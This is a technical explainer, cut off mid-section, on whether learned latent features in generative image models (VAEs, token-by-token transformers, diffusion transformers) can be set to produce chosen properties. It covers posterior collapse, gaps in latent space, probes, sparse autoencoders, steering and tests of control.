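# Controllability of generative image models: can a learned latent feature be set on purpose to produce a chosen property?

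## How image generators store and use learned features

A generative image model is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. Most take a written prompt, such as "a red car on a beach", and return a matching picture. To produce the picture, the model computes long lists of numbers that nobody designed by hand, and some of these numbers vary with properties a person would recognise, such as an object's colour, its shape or how many copies of it there are. A feature is a coordinate, direction or unit inside the model that varies with such a property. Steering means setting or shifting a feature during generation to produce a chosen property, and a model is controllable to the extent that steering works.

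People already control image models with prompts, but some changes are hard to specify in words, such as moving a cup eleven pixels to the left. Models also sometimes fail to follow prompts. *LOCUS* (Huang, 2026), a study of generators that build a picture piece by piece, reports that these models get object attributes wrong most often when a prompt combines several of them. A feature that someone could set directly would provide another way to control the image. Whether such a feature exists depends on what the model stores, where it stores it, and how later stages of the computation use it.

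### Codes, encoders and decoders

A picture 64 pixels wide and 64 high, showing one coloured square on a black background, takes 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers to store as pixels, one each for red, green and blue at every point. Anyone who knows that the picture shows a square on black can describe it with four numbers: horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue. Those four numbers are a latent code for the picture. A network that turns the picture into the code is an encoder, and a network that turns the code into a picture is a decoder. Running the encoder and then the decoder gives a reconstruction, which is good if it is close to the original. *Controlling Generative Models with Continuous Factors of Variations* (Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot, 2020) includes experiments on similar pictures from the dSprites dataset, which holds 737,280 images of this size, each showing a white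 shape whose position, scale and orientation vary across the dataset.

The four-number code is disentangled, which means that each factor of variation has its own coordinate or group of coordinates. Raising only the first number moves the square to the right and changes nothing else. A trained network need not learn a disentangled code. It might store the sum of horizontal position and size in one coordinate and their difference in another. A decoder could still recover both quantities and redraw the square perfectly, but raising the first coordinate alone would both move the square and enlarge it. Position in this code is a direction that combines the two coordinates, so raising both by the same amount moves the square without changing its size.

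### The variational autoencoder

An encoder and decoder trained only to reconstruct pictures provide no rule for choosing new codes. Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced one in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* with the variational autoencoder, or VAE. They assume that every picture $x$ comes from a hidden code $z$ in two steps. First, $z$ is drawn from a fixed distribution, the prior $p(z)$. This is usually a standard Gaussian, in which each coordinate comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then the decoder turns $z$ into a distribution over pictures, $p(x|z)$, and $x is drawn from it. Following these two steps generates a new picture.

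Training needs the reverse as well: given a picture, which codes could have produced it? The exact answer is the posterior, $p(z|x)$. Computing it requires an integral over all possible codes, and with a neural network as decoder nobody can solve that integral. The encoder therefore supplies an approximate posterior, $q(z|x)$. For each picture it outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every coordinate, so that a picture corresponds to a small cloud of codes and not to a single point. Training then adjusts both networks to maximise

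$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards reconstruction by decoding codes drawn from the cloud and scoring how probable the original picture is under the result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. The objective subtracts it, so training rewards the encoder for clouds that, like the prior, are centred near zero and wide. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2024) shows that $\mathcal{L}$ never exceeds $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the picture under the whole model, and that the gap between the two equals the divergence of the encoder's approximation from the true posterior. Raising $\mathcal{L}$ therefore makes the training pictures more probable under the model, or the encoder more accurate, or both.

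With Gaussian clouds the second term has a simple form. Each coordinate costs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The penalty is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every picture, but the coordinate then carries no information about the picture because its distribution never changes. A coordinate that encodes the square's position as $\mu = 2$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a penalty of about 3.8. Training keeps such a coordinate informative only if it improves reconstruction by more than the penalty. When it doesn't, the result is posterior collapse, a failure that *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) associates with very powerful decoders. The decoder models the picture without using the code, so setting the code to a chosen value doesn't change the picture.

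Neither term of the objective refers to position, size or hue. A standard Gaussian has the same shape in every direction, so the prior does not favor storing position along the first coordinate over storing it along a combination of the first three. Disentangled codes sometimes appear, but the basic objective does not require them. The beta-VAE, a variant that weights the divergence more heavily, makes them more likely. The basic objective also does not guarantee that every code produces a sensible picture, since some regions of the latent space may lie outside the clouds of all training pictures.

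In practice, people change a property of a generated image by finding a direction in latent space that corresponds to that property and adding it to the image's latent code. Radford and colleagues first did this with generative adversarial networks in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015). These networks are generators trained against a second network that classifies pictures as real or generated. Radford and colleagues averaged the codes of faces looking left and right, built a "turn" vector from these averages, and used it to change the pose of a face.

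Even when a direction in the latent code controls one property cleanly, setting that property to a chosen value requires knowing how far to move along the direction. Plumerault and colleagues write the relation as $t = g(\langle z, u\rangle)$, where $t$ is the property (say, horizontal position), $u$ is a direction of length 1, $\langle z, u\rangle$ is how far the code $z$ lies along it, and $g$ converts that distance into the property's value. In the dSprites dataset, shapes are spread evenly across the width of the frame but codes follow a bell curve, so equal steps in the code cannot produce equal shifts in the picture. In this case $g(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{erf}(s/\sqrt{2})$, where erf is the error function. The first unit step from the centre moves the shape by about 34% of the available width, and the next by about 14%.

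### Image tokens and token-by-token generation

Language models write text as a sequence of discrete symbols. To use the same machinery for pictures, one first has to turn a picture into symbols, and van den Oord and colleagues showed how. Their encoder shrinks the picture to a grid of vectors. Alongside it the model learns a codebook, a list of $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$. At each place in the grid the model finds the codebook vector nearest to the encoder's output $z_e(x)$,

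$$k = \arg\min_j \| z_e(x) - e_j \|,$$

and keeps only its number, $k$. That number is an image token. The decoder looks up $e_k$ at every place and renders the picture from the resulting grid. With 512 vectors in the codebook, a 128 × 128 picture came down to 32 × 32 tokens, about 42 times fewer bits, and the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

Later systems use larger codebooks. *Janus-Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which uses 16,384 codebook vectors and pictures of 384 × 384 pixels. Its encoder shrinks each side sixteenfold, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 tokens. A choice among 16,384 options takes 14 bits, so the tokens for a whole picture fit in about one kilobyte. Each token roughly represents the look of one small patch. No single token represents "three apples", because a count or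 a layout exists only in how the tokens fit together.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, generates the tokens. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion*, whose model is LlamaGen, give the rule in its standard form:

$$p(q_1, \dots, q_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(q_t \mid q_{<t}, c).$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, which a text encoder has turned into vectors, and $q_{<t}$ stands for all tokens before position $t$. The transformer starts from the prompt and assigns a probability to every codebook entry for the top left corner. The program draws one entry according to these probabilities and appends it to the sequence. The transformer then computes probabilities for the next position, and the process continues row by row to the bottom right. The decoder turns the finished grid into pixels. This order matters for interventions because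 the computation at each position can use the prompt and earlier tokens but not later ones. The program also never revises a token, so a mistake in the third row stays there and affects the rows generated after it.

LlamaGen and Janus-Pro use classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow the prompt more closely. The transformer computes its scores for the next token twice, once with the prompt ($\ell_c$) and once without it ($\ell_u$), and the program combines them as $\ell_u + s(\ell_c - \ell_u)$. A scale $s$ above 1 amplifies the difference the prompt makes. Steering against the prompt must also counteract this amplification.

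The tokenizer and the transformer are trained separately, and a choice that helps one may not help the other. Sun and colleagues found that using 576 tokens per image instead of 256 clearly improved reconstruction, but transformers with fewer than a billion parameters generated better images with 256.

### Diffusion transformers

Diffusion models take another route, and Lu (2026), in *Generative Models*, a textbook, describes them as the driving force behind the best current generators. Such a model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a clean example $x_0$ and mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

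$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; \epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise) as $t$ grows. The network receives $x_t$ and has to predict $\epsilon$, and training minimises the squared error of that prediction. To generate, one starts from pure noise, lets the network predict the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats.

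Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, introduced the version of the diffusion model that uses a transformer as the denoising network. A pretrained VAE encoder reduces each 256 × 256 picture to a 32 × 32 × 4 block of numbers, and the diffusion model learns to generate these blocks instead of pixels. The transformer divides each block into patches, 2 × 2 in the most detailed setting, which gives a sequence of 256 positions. It processes all the positions together, and each can use information from every other. After the last denoising step, the VAE decoder turns the clean block into a picture. Peebles and Xie used 250 denoising steps for most of their measurements. Some recent generators use only one, including two that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine in *D-Scope*.

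A diffusion transformer revises the whole picture over many steps, while a token-by-token model fixes each patch before generating the next. But the diffusion model can change less of the picture as the noise is removed. Huang cites earlier work on diffusion models in which the composition of the scene settled in the early steps, while style and texture could still change later.

### The residual stream

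Both kinds of transformer keep a running internal state at each position, a vector that starts as a description of the input there and passes through a stack of blocks. No block replaces the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result. For the diffusion transformer, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) gives the two additions within a block in a form that simplifies to

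$$h' = h + \alpha_1 \odot \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \alpha_2 \odot \mathrm{MLP}(h').$$

Attention brings in information from other positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network) processes each position separately. The factors $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ scale these contributions coordinate by coordinate, and depend on the noise level and the class label or other condition.

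This running state is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of treating it as a channel that every block reads from and writes to. In the larger Janus-Pro model, it has 4,096 numbers at each position and passes through 30 blocks. Because blocks only add to the stream, a vector inserted halfway through stays in the sum for all later blocks to read, unless one of them writes something that cancels it. This makes the residual stream the natural place to look for features and to intervene on them.

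### Finding a feature

The simplest tool is a linear probe. To find out whether the residual stream carries the colour of an object, one generates many pictures, saves the state $h$ at chosen positions, labels each state with the colour in the finished picture, and trains a classifier of the form

$$p(\text{colour} = c \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)_c .$$

The classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$ for each colour, and the softmax function converts these sums into probabilities. If it does well on pictures it was not trained on, the property is readable from $h$. The classifier is deliberately simple so that it can only detect information that lies along a direction in $h$. A more powerful one might compute the colour from scattered hints. The row of $W$ for red is then a candidate direction for steering towards red.

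A feature found by a probe is only a candidate, because the probe records a correlation between states and pictures. Huang points to experiments in which researchers erased readable information from a network without changing its behaviour. In an early successful case, Radford and colleagues drew 52 boxes by hand around windows in generated bedrooms, trained a logistic regression to tell activity inside the boxes from activity elsewhere, and switched off the 200 groups of units with positive weights. The generator mostly stopped drawing windows, and some turned into doors or mirrors. Picture quality also fell, so the units evidently had other uses as well.

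A probe needs labels, so it finds only properties that somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. It is a small network trained to rewrite a state as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, usually one with many more entries than the state has numbers. In the form that Xu and colleagues use, with $a$ for the feature activations and leaving aside any rescaling of the input, encoding and decoding are

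$$a = \phi\big(W_{enc}(h - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{dec}\, a + b_{dec}.$$

The function $\phi$ sets most activations to zero. One version keeps only the few largest, and another drops everything below a learned threshold. The decoding step is $\hat h = b_{dec} + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + \dots$, where the vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, is the SAE feature direction of feature $i$. Training balances accuracy against sparsity. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), a study of language models, gives a common form of the loss as $\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \|a\|_0$, where $\|a\|_0$ is the number of active features and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each.

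Jørgensen and Hansen suggest viewing an SAE as a collection of linear probes without labels, which seems the most useful view here. The encoder detects features, and the decoder holds the directions that people add when they steer. Someone still has to work out what each feature represents, typically by looking at the image patches that activate it most. The SAE may also lack the feature a user wants, because it is trained to reconstruct internal states accurately, not to capture every property.

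### Acting on a feature

Once there is a direction, steering is an addition. At chosen positions, and in a diffusion model at chosen denoising steps, one replaces the state $h$ by

$$h' = h + \rho R\, u,$$

where $u$ is the direction scaled to length 1 and $\rho$ is the strength. The factor $R$ is there because states differ in size from block to block and from step to step. Xu and colleagues set it to the typical length of a state at the same block and step, so that a strength of 0.1 adds a vector one tenth as long as the state usually is. The model then carries on as normal.

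A feature can also be set to a chosen value instead of shifted. Jørgensen and Hansen fix the activation of one SAE feature at a value $\alpha$, decode, and add back the part of the original state that the SAE failed to capture. This reduces to $h' = h + (\alpha - a_i)\, d_i$, which is again an addition along the feature's direction, but the amount now depends on how active the feature already was. Neither method guarantees a particular result in the image, because the model's remaining blocks and steps determine what effect the edit has.

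Activation patching doesn't require a direction. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, define it as overwriting some of a network's internal states during one run with states saved from a run on a different input. They list other names for it, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it using three runs of a language model. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the state at one layer and one position with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the copied state was enough to produce that answer in the new setting. If the answer doesn't change, the information that distinguishes the two prompts was somewhere else.

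Huang applies this method to image generation, using pairs of prompts such as "a red car" and "a blue car". Huang copies states from one run (the donor) over those of the other (the receiver) at a chosen layer and stretch of the token sequence, then checks whether the receiver's car takes on the donor's colour. The prompts differ in a single word because a copied state carries every difference between the two runs, not just the colour. A negative result is harder to interpret than in the language example, because every later position still has access to the receiver's prompt and may restore the original colour.

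Patching also requires a donor run that already shows the wanted property. This works for a researcher studying where in the sequence a car's colour can still be changed. But a user whose model fails to draw a blue car has no donor run to copy from, and needs a direction instead.

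## Why reconstructing an image differs from generating one to order

An autoencoder (an encoder and decoder trained together) can redraw photographs almost perfectly and still be useless to someone who wants a picture of exactly three apples. Both tasks use the same decoder, but in redrawing, the encoder computes the code from an existing image, while drawing to order requires choosing a code without one. Most of the possible problems with control follow from this difference.

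### The two tasks

Let $E$ be the encoder, $D$ the decoder and $p_{data}$ the distribution of real pictures. An autoencoder reconstructs well when

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}\; d\big(D(E(x)),\, x\big)$$

is small, where $d$ is some measure of the difference between two pictures, such as the mean squared difference of their pixels.

Control needs two more functions. A measuring function $a$ takes a picture and returns the property of interest, such as the hue of an object or the number of apples. A selection rule $s$ takes a requested value $v$ and returns a code. Control works when

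$$a\big(D(s(v))\big) = v$$

for the values someone might request. No original picture appears in this condition. In reconstruction the encoder has access to the right answer before the decoder draws it, whereas in control the code has to come from the request alone. Editing an existing picture lies in between. The code starts as $E(x)$, but after the edit it need not be the code of any real picture, and the reconstruction error no longer covers it.

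A low reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee control. Someone must also know which code corresponds to each value of the property. The decoder must have been trained on codes near the chosen one, and its output must depend on the part of the code that the user sets. The other properties should either stay the same or depend on the rest of the code.

### Knowing the code, and a decoder that uses it

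The earlier code that mixed position with size still allowed perfect reconstruction, and the same can happen with any autoencoder. If an invertible function $T$ scrambles the autoencoder's codes, the decoder $D(T^{-1}(z))$ undoes the scrambling exactly. The scrambled model has the same reconstruction error as the original, so we can't use that error to identify which coordinate to set.

One way round this is to search for a code instead of computing it. *Linear Probes Can Guide* (2026) describes generators that produce codes by gradual denoising. It uses a readout of the property, such as a classifier applied to the code, to guide the denoising towards codes with the wanted value. This needs no formula for $s$, but the readout must remain accurate on generated codes.

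Even a correct map does not help after posterior collapse. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2023), in *Matching Aggregate Posteriors in the Variational Autoencoder*, point out that collapse can affect only some of the coordinates, and the others may carry enough information for a faithful reconstruction. Reconstruction error therefore does not reveal the collapse. Rosca, Lakshminarayanan and Mohamed (2018), in *Distribution Matching in Variational Inference*, gave a VAE 1,000 coordinates for a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, and it used only a few of them.

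The whole code can also collapse unnoticed, because a decoder that predicts each pixel from the true pixels before it can score well on the reconstruction term without using the code.

It would be natural to blame collapse on poor optimisation. Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Problematic Global Optima of Variational Autoencoders*, show that it can occur even at the best possible value of the VAE objective. In their simplest example the data are single numbers,

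$$x = \theta z + \epsilon,$$

where $z$ is standard normal and the noise $\epsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2 - \theta^2$. The variance of $x$ is then $\sigma^2$ for any $\theta$ between 0 and $\sigma$, so all these models fit the data equally well. A Gaussian encoder can match the exact posterior in each of them, so they also reach the same value of the VAE objective. But when $\theta$ is close to $\sigma$ the code nearly determines $x$, and when $\theta = 0$ it has no effect. Nothing in the objective favours the controllable model. Yacoby and colleagues propose adding the preference by hand, for instance by requiring a minimum amount of information in the code while fitting the decoder, and training the encoder afterwards.

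A property stored in several places causes a different failure. Suppose the encoder writes an object's hue $h$ into two coordinates, so that $z_1 = z_2 = h$ for every picture, and the decoder draws the hue $w z_1 + (1-w) z_2$. Because the two coordinates are always equal, reconstruction is perfect for any weight $w$, and the training pictures don't determine $w$. If $z_1$ is then changed to a new value $v$ while $z_2$ stays at $h$, the decoder draws the hue $wv + (1-w)h$. The change succeeds if $w = 1$, goes halfway if $w = 0.5$ and has no effect if $w = 0$, although a probe could read the original hue from $z_1$ without error in all three cases.

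Some training methods make it more likely that several coordinates encode the same property. Rosca and colleagues trained adversarial autoencoders, which use a classifier to push the overall distribution of codes towards the prior, and found that these spread information densely over their 1,000 coordinates. This doesn't prove that any single property was encoded twice, but someone setting one coordinate of a dense code has more reason to worry that others also affect the property. And if a coordinate encodes several properties, setting it to change one also changes the rest.

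### Holes in the latent space

The remaining requirement is that the decoder was trained near the chosen code, and researchers have measured this one most directly. In a small example where this requirement fails, half the training pictures show a red square, half show a blue square, and the code has one coordinate. The encoder turns every red picture into a cloud of codes centred at −1 and every blue picture into a cloud centred at +1, both with standard deviation 0.1. The codes then have mean 0 and variance $1^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.01$. The standard normal prior has mean 0 and variance 1, so the codes seem to match it if only the mean and variance are checked.

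About 38% of draws from the prior fall between −0.5 and 0.5, but a training code lands there only about three times in ten million, because it would have to lie at least five standard deviations from the centre of its cloud. Training covers the midpoint, 0, least of all, so it hardly constrains what the decoder draws there. The decoder might draw a purple square, a blurred overlay of red and blue, or a red square that flips to blue at some arbitrary threshold, and the reconstruction error would be practically the same in each case. A user who chooses the midpoint to get purple therefore can't count on getting it.

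Researchers call the distribution of codes over the whole training set the aggregate posterior, $q(z)$. It appears in an identity that splits the VAE's penalty into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x;z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

Here $I(x;z)$ is the mutual information, the amount of information the code carries about the picture, and the last term measures the mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. In the example the total penalty is 2.31 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Telling red from blue requires $\ln 2 = 0.69$ nats, and the other 1.61 comes from the mismatch. Because the VAE objective penalises the sum, a heavier penalty can close the hole, but it also removes information from the code. Saha and colleagues use this identity to explain why heavier penalties tend to end in posterior collapse.

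Extra coordinates make the problem worse. With ten independent coordinates of this kind, fewer than 1% of prior draws would avoid the empty middle band in all ten. De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker reproduce the hole problem with only two coordinates, and in one case the second is unused. But the gap can be minor in spaces this small. Bauer and Mnih (2019) found in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders* that correcting the prior of a two-coordinate model made little difference to its fit.

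In larger models the mismatch is substantial. Rosca and colleagues trained VAEs on coloured digits, on faces and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and estimated the mismatch, $D_{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$, for each. More flexible encoders didn't reduce it. They also compared two versions of one CIFAR-10 model that differed only in how the decoder represented the probability of a pixel value. The version with better reconstructions had a mismatch of 256.7, against 44.7 for the other, and its random samples were no better. Better reconstruction had led the encoder to store more information in the codes, which moved them further from the prior.

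They also used the holes to produce bad pictures on purpose, by drawing many codes from the prior and decoding those with the lowest density under $q(z)$. The digits had thickened strokes, and the faces and photographs had strong white backgrounds. These codes were scattered throughout the prior, so a user could not exclude them by avoiding one region of the space. The model's own probability estimates would not have helped either, since the VAE rated the bad pictures as more likely than real ones on faces and CIFAR-10.

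Bauer and Mnih trained a small network to filter draws from the prior, accepting each code $z$ with a learned probability. On handwritten digits, with a rule that always accepted the hundredth attempt, the filter accepted about 1.5% of earlier attempts. Without that rule, it accepted about two in a million. Multiplying all acceptance probabilities by a constant changes the acceptance rate without changing the distribution of accepted codes, so these figures don't measure how much of the space training covered. The ranking of codes by acceptance probability is more informative. Of 10,000 draws, those with probabilities near 1 decoded into clean digits, while those below $10^{-10}$ looked poor.

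In their most useful experiment here, they kept the encoder and decoder fixed and fitted only the filter. The reconstruction error therefore stayed at 63.2 nats, while the VAE's overall loss fell from 89.0 to 87.3. On Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, the loss fell from 110.8 to 108.8 with the reconstruction error fixed at 73.6. A generator can thus improve without any change in how it reconstructs, because its codes are drawn from a better distribution.

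### Filling the holes

Remedies change the prior, the codes or the decoder. The filter changes the prior. A more flexible prior, made from a chain of invertible neural transformations, did better on the same digits, and combining it with the filter did better still. Saha and colleagues change the codes instead. They estimate $q(z)$ from the codes of a random subset of training pictures and penalise only its distance from the prior, so training no longer directly penalises the information in each code.

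Diffusion models avoid the original mismatch because, as De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker explain, the noisiest state in training has the same standard Gaussian distribution as the noise from which generation starts. But most image generators run diffusion on the codes of an autoencoder, whose decoder must still turn whatever codes the diffusion model produces into images. If the training codes lie in separate clusters, some generated codes may fall between them.

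Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*, measured this for 13 published autoencoders. They measured quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the mean and covariance of an image classifier's features for two sets of pictures. A lower FID is better. Reconstruction FID compares original pictures with their reconstructions, while generation FID compares real pictures with those from a diffusion model trained on the autoencoder's codes. The researchers trained one or two such models per autoencoder on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

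Reconstruction FID had almost no linear relation to generation FID. Autoencoders with better PSNR, a stricter measure that compares each picture with its own reconstruction pixel by pixel, tended to give worse generated images, with correlations of about −0.8. The researchers then decoded points halfway between each code and a near neighbour. The FID of these decoded images correlated with generation FID at 0.82 to 0.92. In autoencoders trained only to reconstruct, the neighbour often showed something unrelated and the halfway point decoded into an invalid picture.

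Their explanation is the same as in the example of the red and blue squares. A decoder makes fewer mistakes when the codes of different pictures lie far apart, so training for reconstruction opens gaps between codes, and generated codes fall into those gaps. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Five of the 13 autoencoders were trained purely for reconstruction and most of the others had help from a pretrained vision model, so part of the pattern may reflect that help. The success of the halfway test is better evidence because it probes the gaps directly.

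Another remedy is to train the decoder on slightly wrong codes. Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RPiAE*, add Gaussian noise to the encoder's output during training, a technique from an earlier autoencoder called RAE. Decoders vary in how much noise they tolerate. *Towards Controllable Image Generation through Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models* (2026) adds increasing noise to the vectors that steer two generators. One produced visibly degraded pictures once the noise strength passed 0.4. The other kept producing good pictures but with altered content, which is still a failure if the user asked for something else. The generators were trained on different datasets, so the comparison is loose.

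### What good reconstruction contributes

Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Tilted Seesaw* that good reconstruction helps control, although so far it has looked irrelevant or even harmful. They noticed that developers of recent autoencoders tend to choose the version with the best generation FID even when it reconstructs worse, and they think this damages control.

The argument concerns controls taken from a picture, such as a map of its edges or of the distance to each surface. If $a$ extracts the map, the condition drift of an autoencoder is $\|a(x) - a(D(E(x)))\|$, the amount by which the map changes when the picture $x$ is encoded by $E$ and decoded by $D$. If a diffusion model learns perfectly which codes go with which map, picking a map and generating a code for it is equivalent to picking a real picture and encoding it. The average control error must therefore equal the average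 drift, however large the diffusion model is.

Decoder drift limits imitation more than it limits control. If a decoder shifts everything one pixel to the left, a perfect imitator of the training codes will place every object one pixel too far left, but a user who knows about the shift can correct for it by asking for a position one pixel to the right. Drift becomes a hard limit when the decoder cannot draw the wanted detail, such as small legible lettering, from any code.

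Cao and colleagues tested 33 variants of autoencoders from six families on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They measured how far the reconstructions drifted from the originals in edges, depth, segmentation into objects, facial identity and general content. Ranking the autoencoders by PSNR gave almost the same order as ranking them by drift, with rank correlations above 0.96. The correlation was about 0.9 for reconstruction FID, but only around 0.1 for generation FID on most kinds of drift.

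The contrast is less decisive than it looks. The researchers took generation FID from the developers' own reports, and their full results list it for only six of the 33 variants. With six points, a rank correlation of 0.1 is compatible with almost any true relation. The agreement between PSNR and drift is also unsurprising, since both compare a picture with its own reconstruction and neither involves a generated picture.

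The direct test of control used two autoencoders, VA-VAE and RAE, each with its own diffusion model. The researchers trained a ControlNet for each. A ControlNet is a trainable copy of parts of a diffusion model that takes an edge or depth map as extra input and steers the frozen original. Lower scores are better in the results below, except for PSNR.

| Measurement | VA-VAE | RAE |
|---|---|---|
| Generation FID without control | 2.17 | 1.51 |
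| PSNR of reconstructions | 24.5 | 18.4 |
| Edge drift | 0.129 | 0.184 |
| Edge error in controlled pictures | 0.196 | 0.202 |
| FID of edge-controlled pictures | 11.59 | 76.28 |
| Depth drift | 0.028 | 0.052 |
| Error in predicting depth from the code | 0.108 | 0.104 |
| Depth error in controlled pictures | 0.128 | 0.197 |
| FID of depth-controlled pictures | 5.99 | 51.02 |

RAE generated better pictures without control but much worse ones with it, which supports the warning against choosing an autoencoder by generation FID. It is less clear whether drift was the cause. If the errors and the drift are on the same scale, as they appear to be, the depth error was about four times the drift for both autoencoders, so most of it had another source. For edges, the two autoencoders differed considerably in drift but hardly at all in control error. Training was also slower and less stable with RAE.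 *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* describes how ControlNets at first ignore the extra input during training and then suddenly start to follow it. With only two autoencoders, it is hard to tell whether lost detail or difficult training caused RAE's worse results with control.

The depth results also show that being able to predict a property from an image's codes does not guarantee control over that property. A small network predicted depth slightly better from RAE's codes than from VA-VAE's, but depth control was much worse with RAE.

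Gong and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of better reconstruction. They fine-tuned a pretrained vision model as an encoder, with a penalty that kept its codes near those of the original model. Weakening the penalty in two steps improved reconstruction FID from 0.50 to 0.33 and then 0.22. They then trained an image editor on each version and had a vision-language model score the edits. As reconstruction improved, the score for picture quality and preservation of the original image rose from 8.34 to 8.77, but the score for following the instruction fell from 5.23 to 4.66.

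The trade-off seems to come from the codes rather than from reconstruction itself. In another comparison, the researchers froze the encoder and the compression stage and trained only the decoder further. Reconstruction FID improved from 1.57 to 0.50, and this time both scores rose, instruction following from 4.72 to 5.23 and preservation from 7.87 to 8.34. Control benefits when the decoder draws the same codes more faithfully, but may suffer when the codes are rearranged to make reconstruction easier.

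On this evidence, reconstruction matters for control because it limits how much detail can survive an edit. But accurate reconstruction does not show which code produces a given property, ensure that codes between the training codes produce usable images, or make the decoder use a feature. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder may accurately reconstruct a model's internal state, yet adding one of its features may not change the picture.

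*ScoreDial* (2026), which describes a method for setting visual attributes that people have rated, first tests reconstruction alone. It passes 847 rated pictures of tyres, car interiors, food and soap through the autoencoder without steering and measures how much the rated attribute changes. The average change was between 0.42% and 1.83% of the range over which users can set the attribute, which rules out the autoencoder as an important source of error. A separate experiment tests whether the attribute follows the requested value.

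### Five tests of control

Such an experiment needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on the type of model. The five tests below apply to a VAE coordinate, a direction in a transformer and a written prompt. They all rely on the measuring function $a$, which in practice is a classifier, an object detector or a group of human raters, so they are only as accurate as $a$ is.

*Success* is the share of attempts in which the picture has the requested property. For $N$ attempts with requested values $v_i$ and resulting pictures $x_i$, it is

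$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x_i) = v_i\big],$$

with some tolerance for continuous properties such as position. The figure means little without a baseline. If a generator paints 60% of its cars red anyway, a feature that does nothing will score 60% when someone uses it to request red.

*Override* removes that advantage by giving the feature a value that conflicts with the rest of the input. For example, the feature is set to red when the prompt asks for a blue car or the starting picture shows one. The score is the share of pictures in which the car turns out red. A feature can pass the success test and fail this one if the decoder takes the colour from another source whenever that source conflicts with the feature, as with the duplicated hue above.

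*Selectivity* is how far everything except the requested property stays unchanged. The natural comparison is an unsteered picture made from the same prompt and random noise. If steering turns the car red but also changes its model and the street, selectivity is low. Strong steering can raise override and lower selectivity at the same time, so both should be measured at the same steering strength. When there is no starting picture to preserve, selectivity depends on whether the other properties can still vary freely, so a red setting that always produces sports cars is not selective.

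*Calibration* is how closely the amount of a property in the picture follows the value that was set. It applies to properties that come in degrees or can be counted. A size feature can enlarge an object at every step and still be badly calibrated, for example if raising the value from 0.1 to 0.5 has hardly any effect but raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 doubles the size. A user can correct for this by inverting the curve that relates value to size, but only if the curve stays the same from picture to picture.

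*Coverage* is the share of property values, or combinations of them, that can be obtained. The code with two clusters might produce red and blue every time but never purple, so its success on the colours it has is perfect while its coverage of the colours between them is poor. Combinations are harder to cover. A model that draws red squares and blue circles on request may fail to draw a blue square if blue and square never occurred together in training. Coverage also depends on how many attempts the user may make. This matters most for prompts, which people can keep rewording until they get the picture they want or give up.

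## A variational autoencoder asked for a named concept

The rule that turns a request into a latent code can be a trained network. Higgins, Sonnerat and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built such a network, the Symbol-Concept Association Network (SCAN), for a generator that draws rooms. A user enters a symbol such as "white suitcase", a small network converts it into a latent code, and the decoder of a variational autoencoder renders the code as an image. This only works if each property of the room has its own coordinates in the code. To get such a code from unlabelled pictures, the researchers trained the autoencoder as a beta-VAE.

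### What a heavier divergence penalty does

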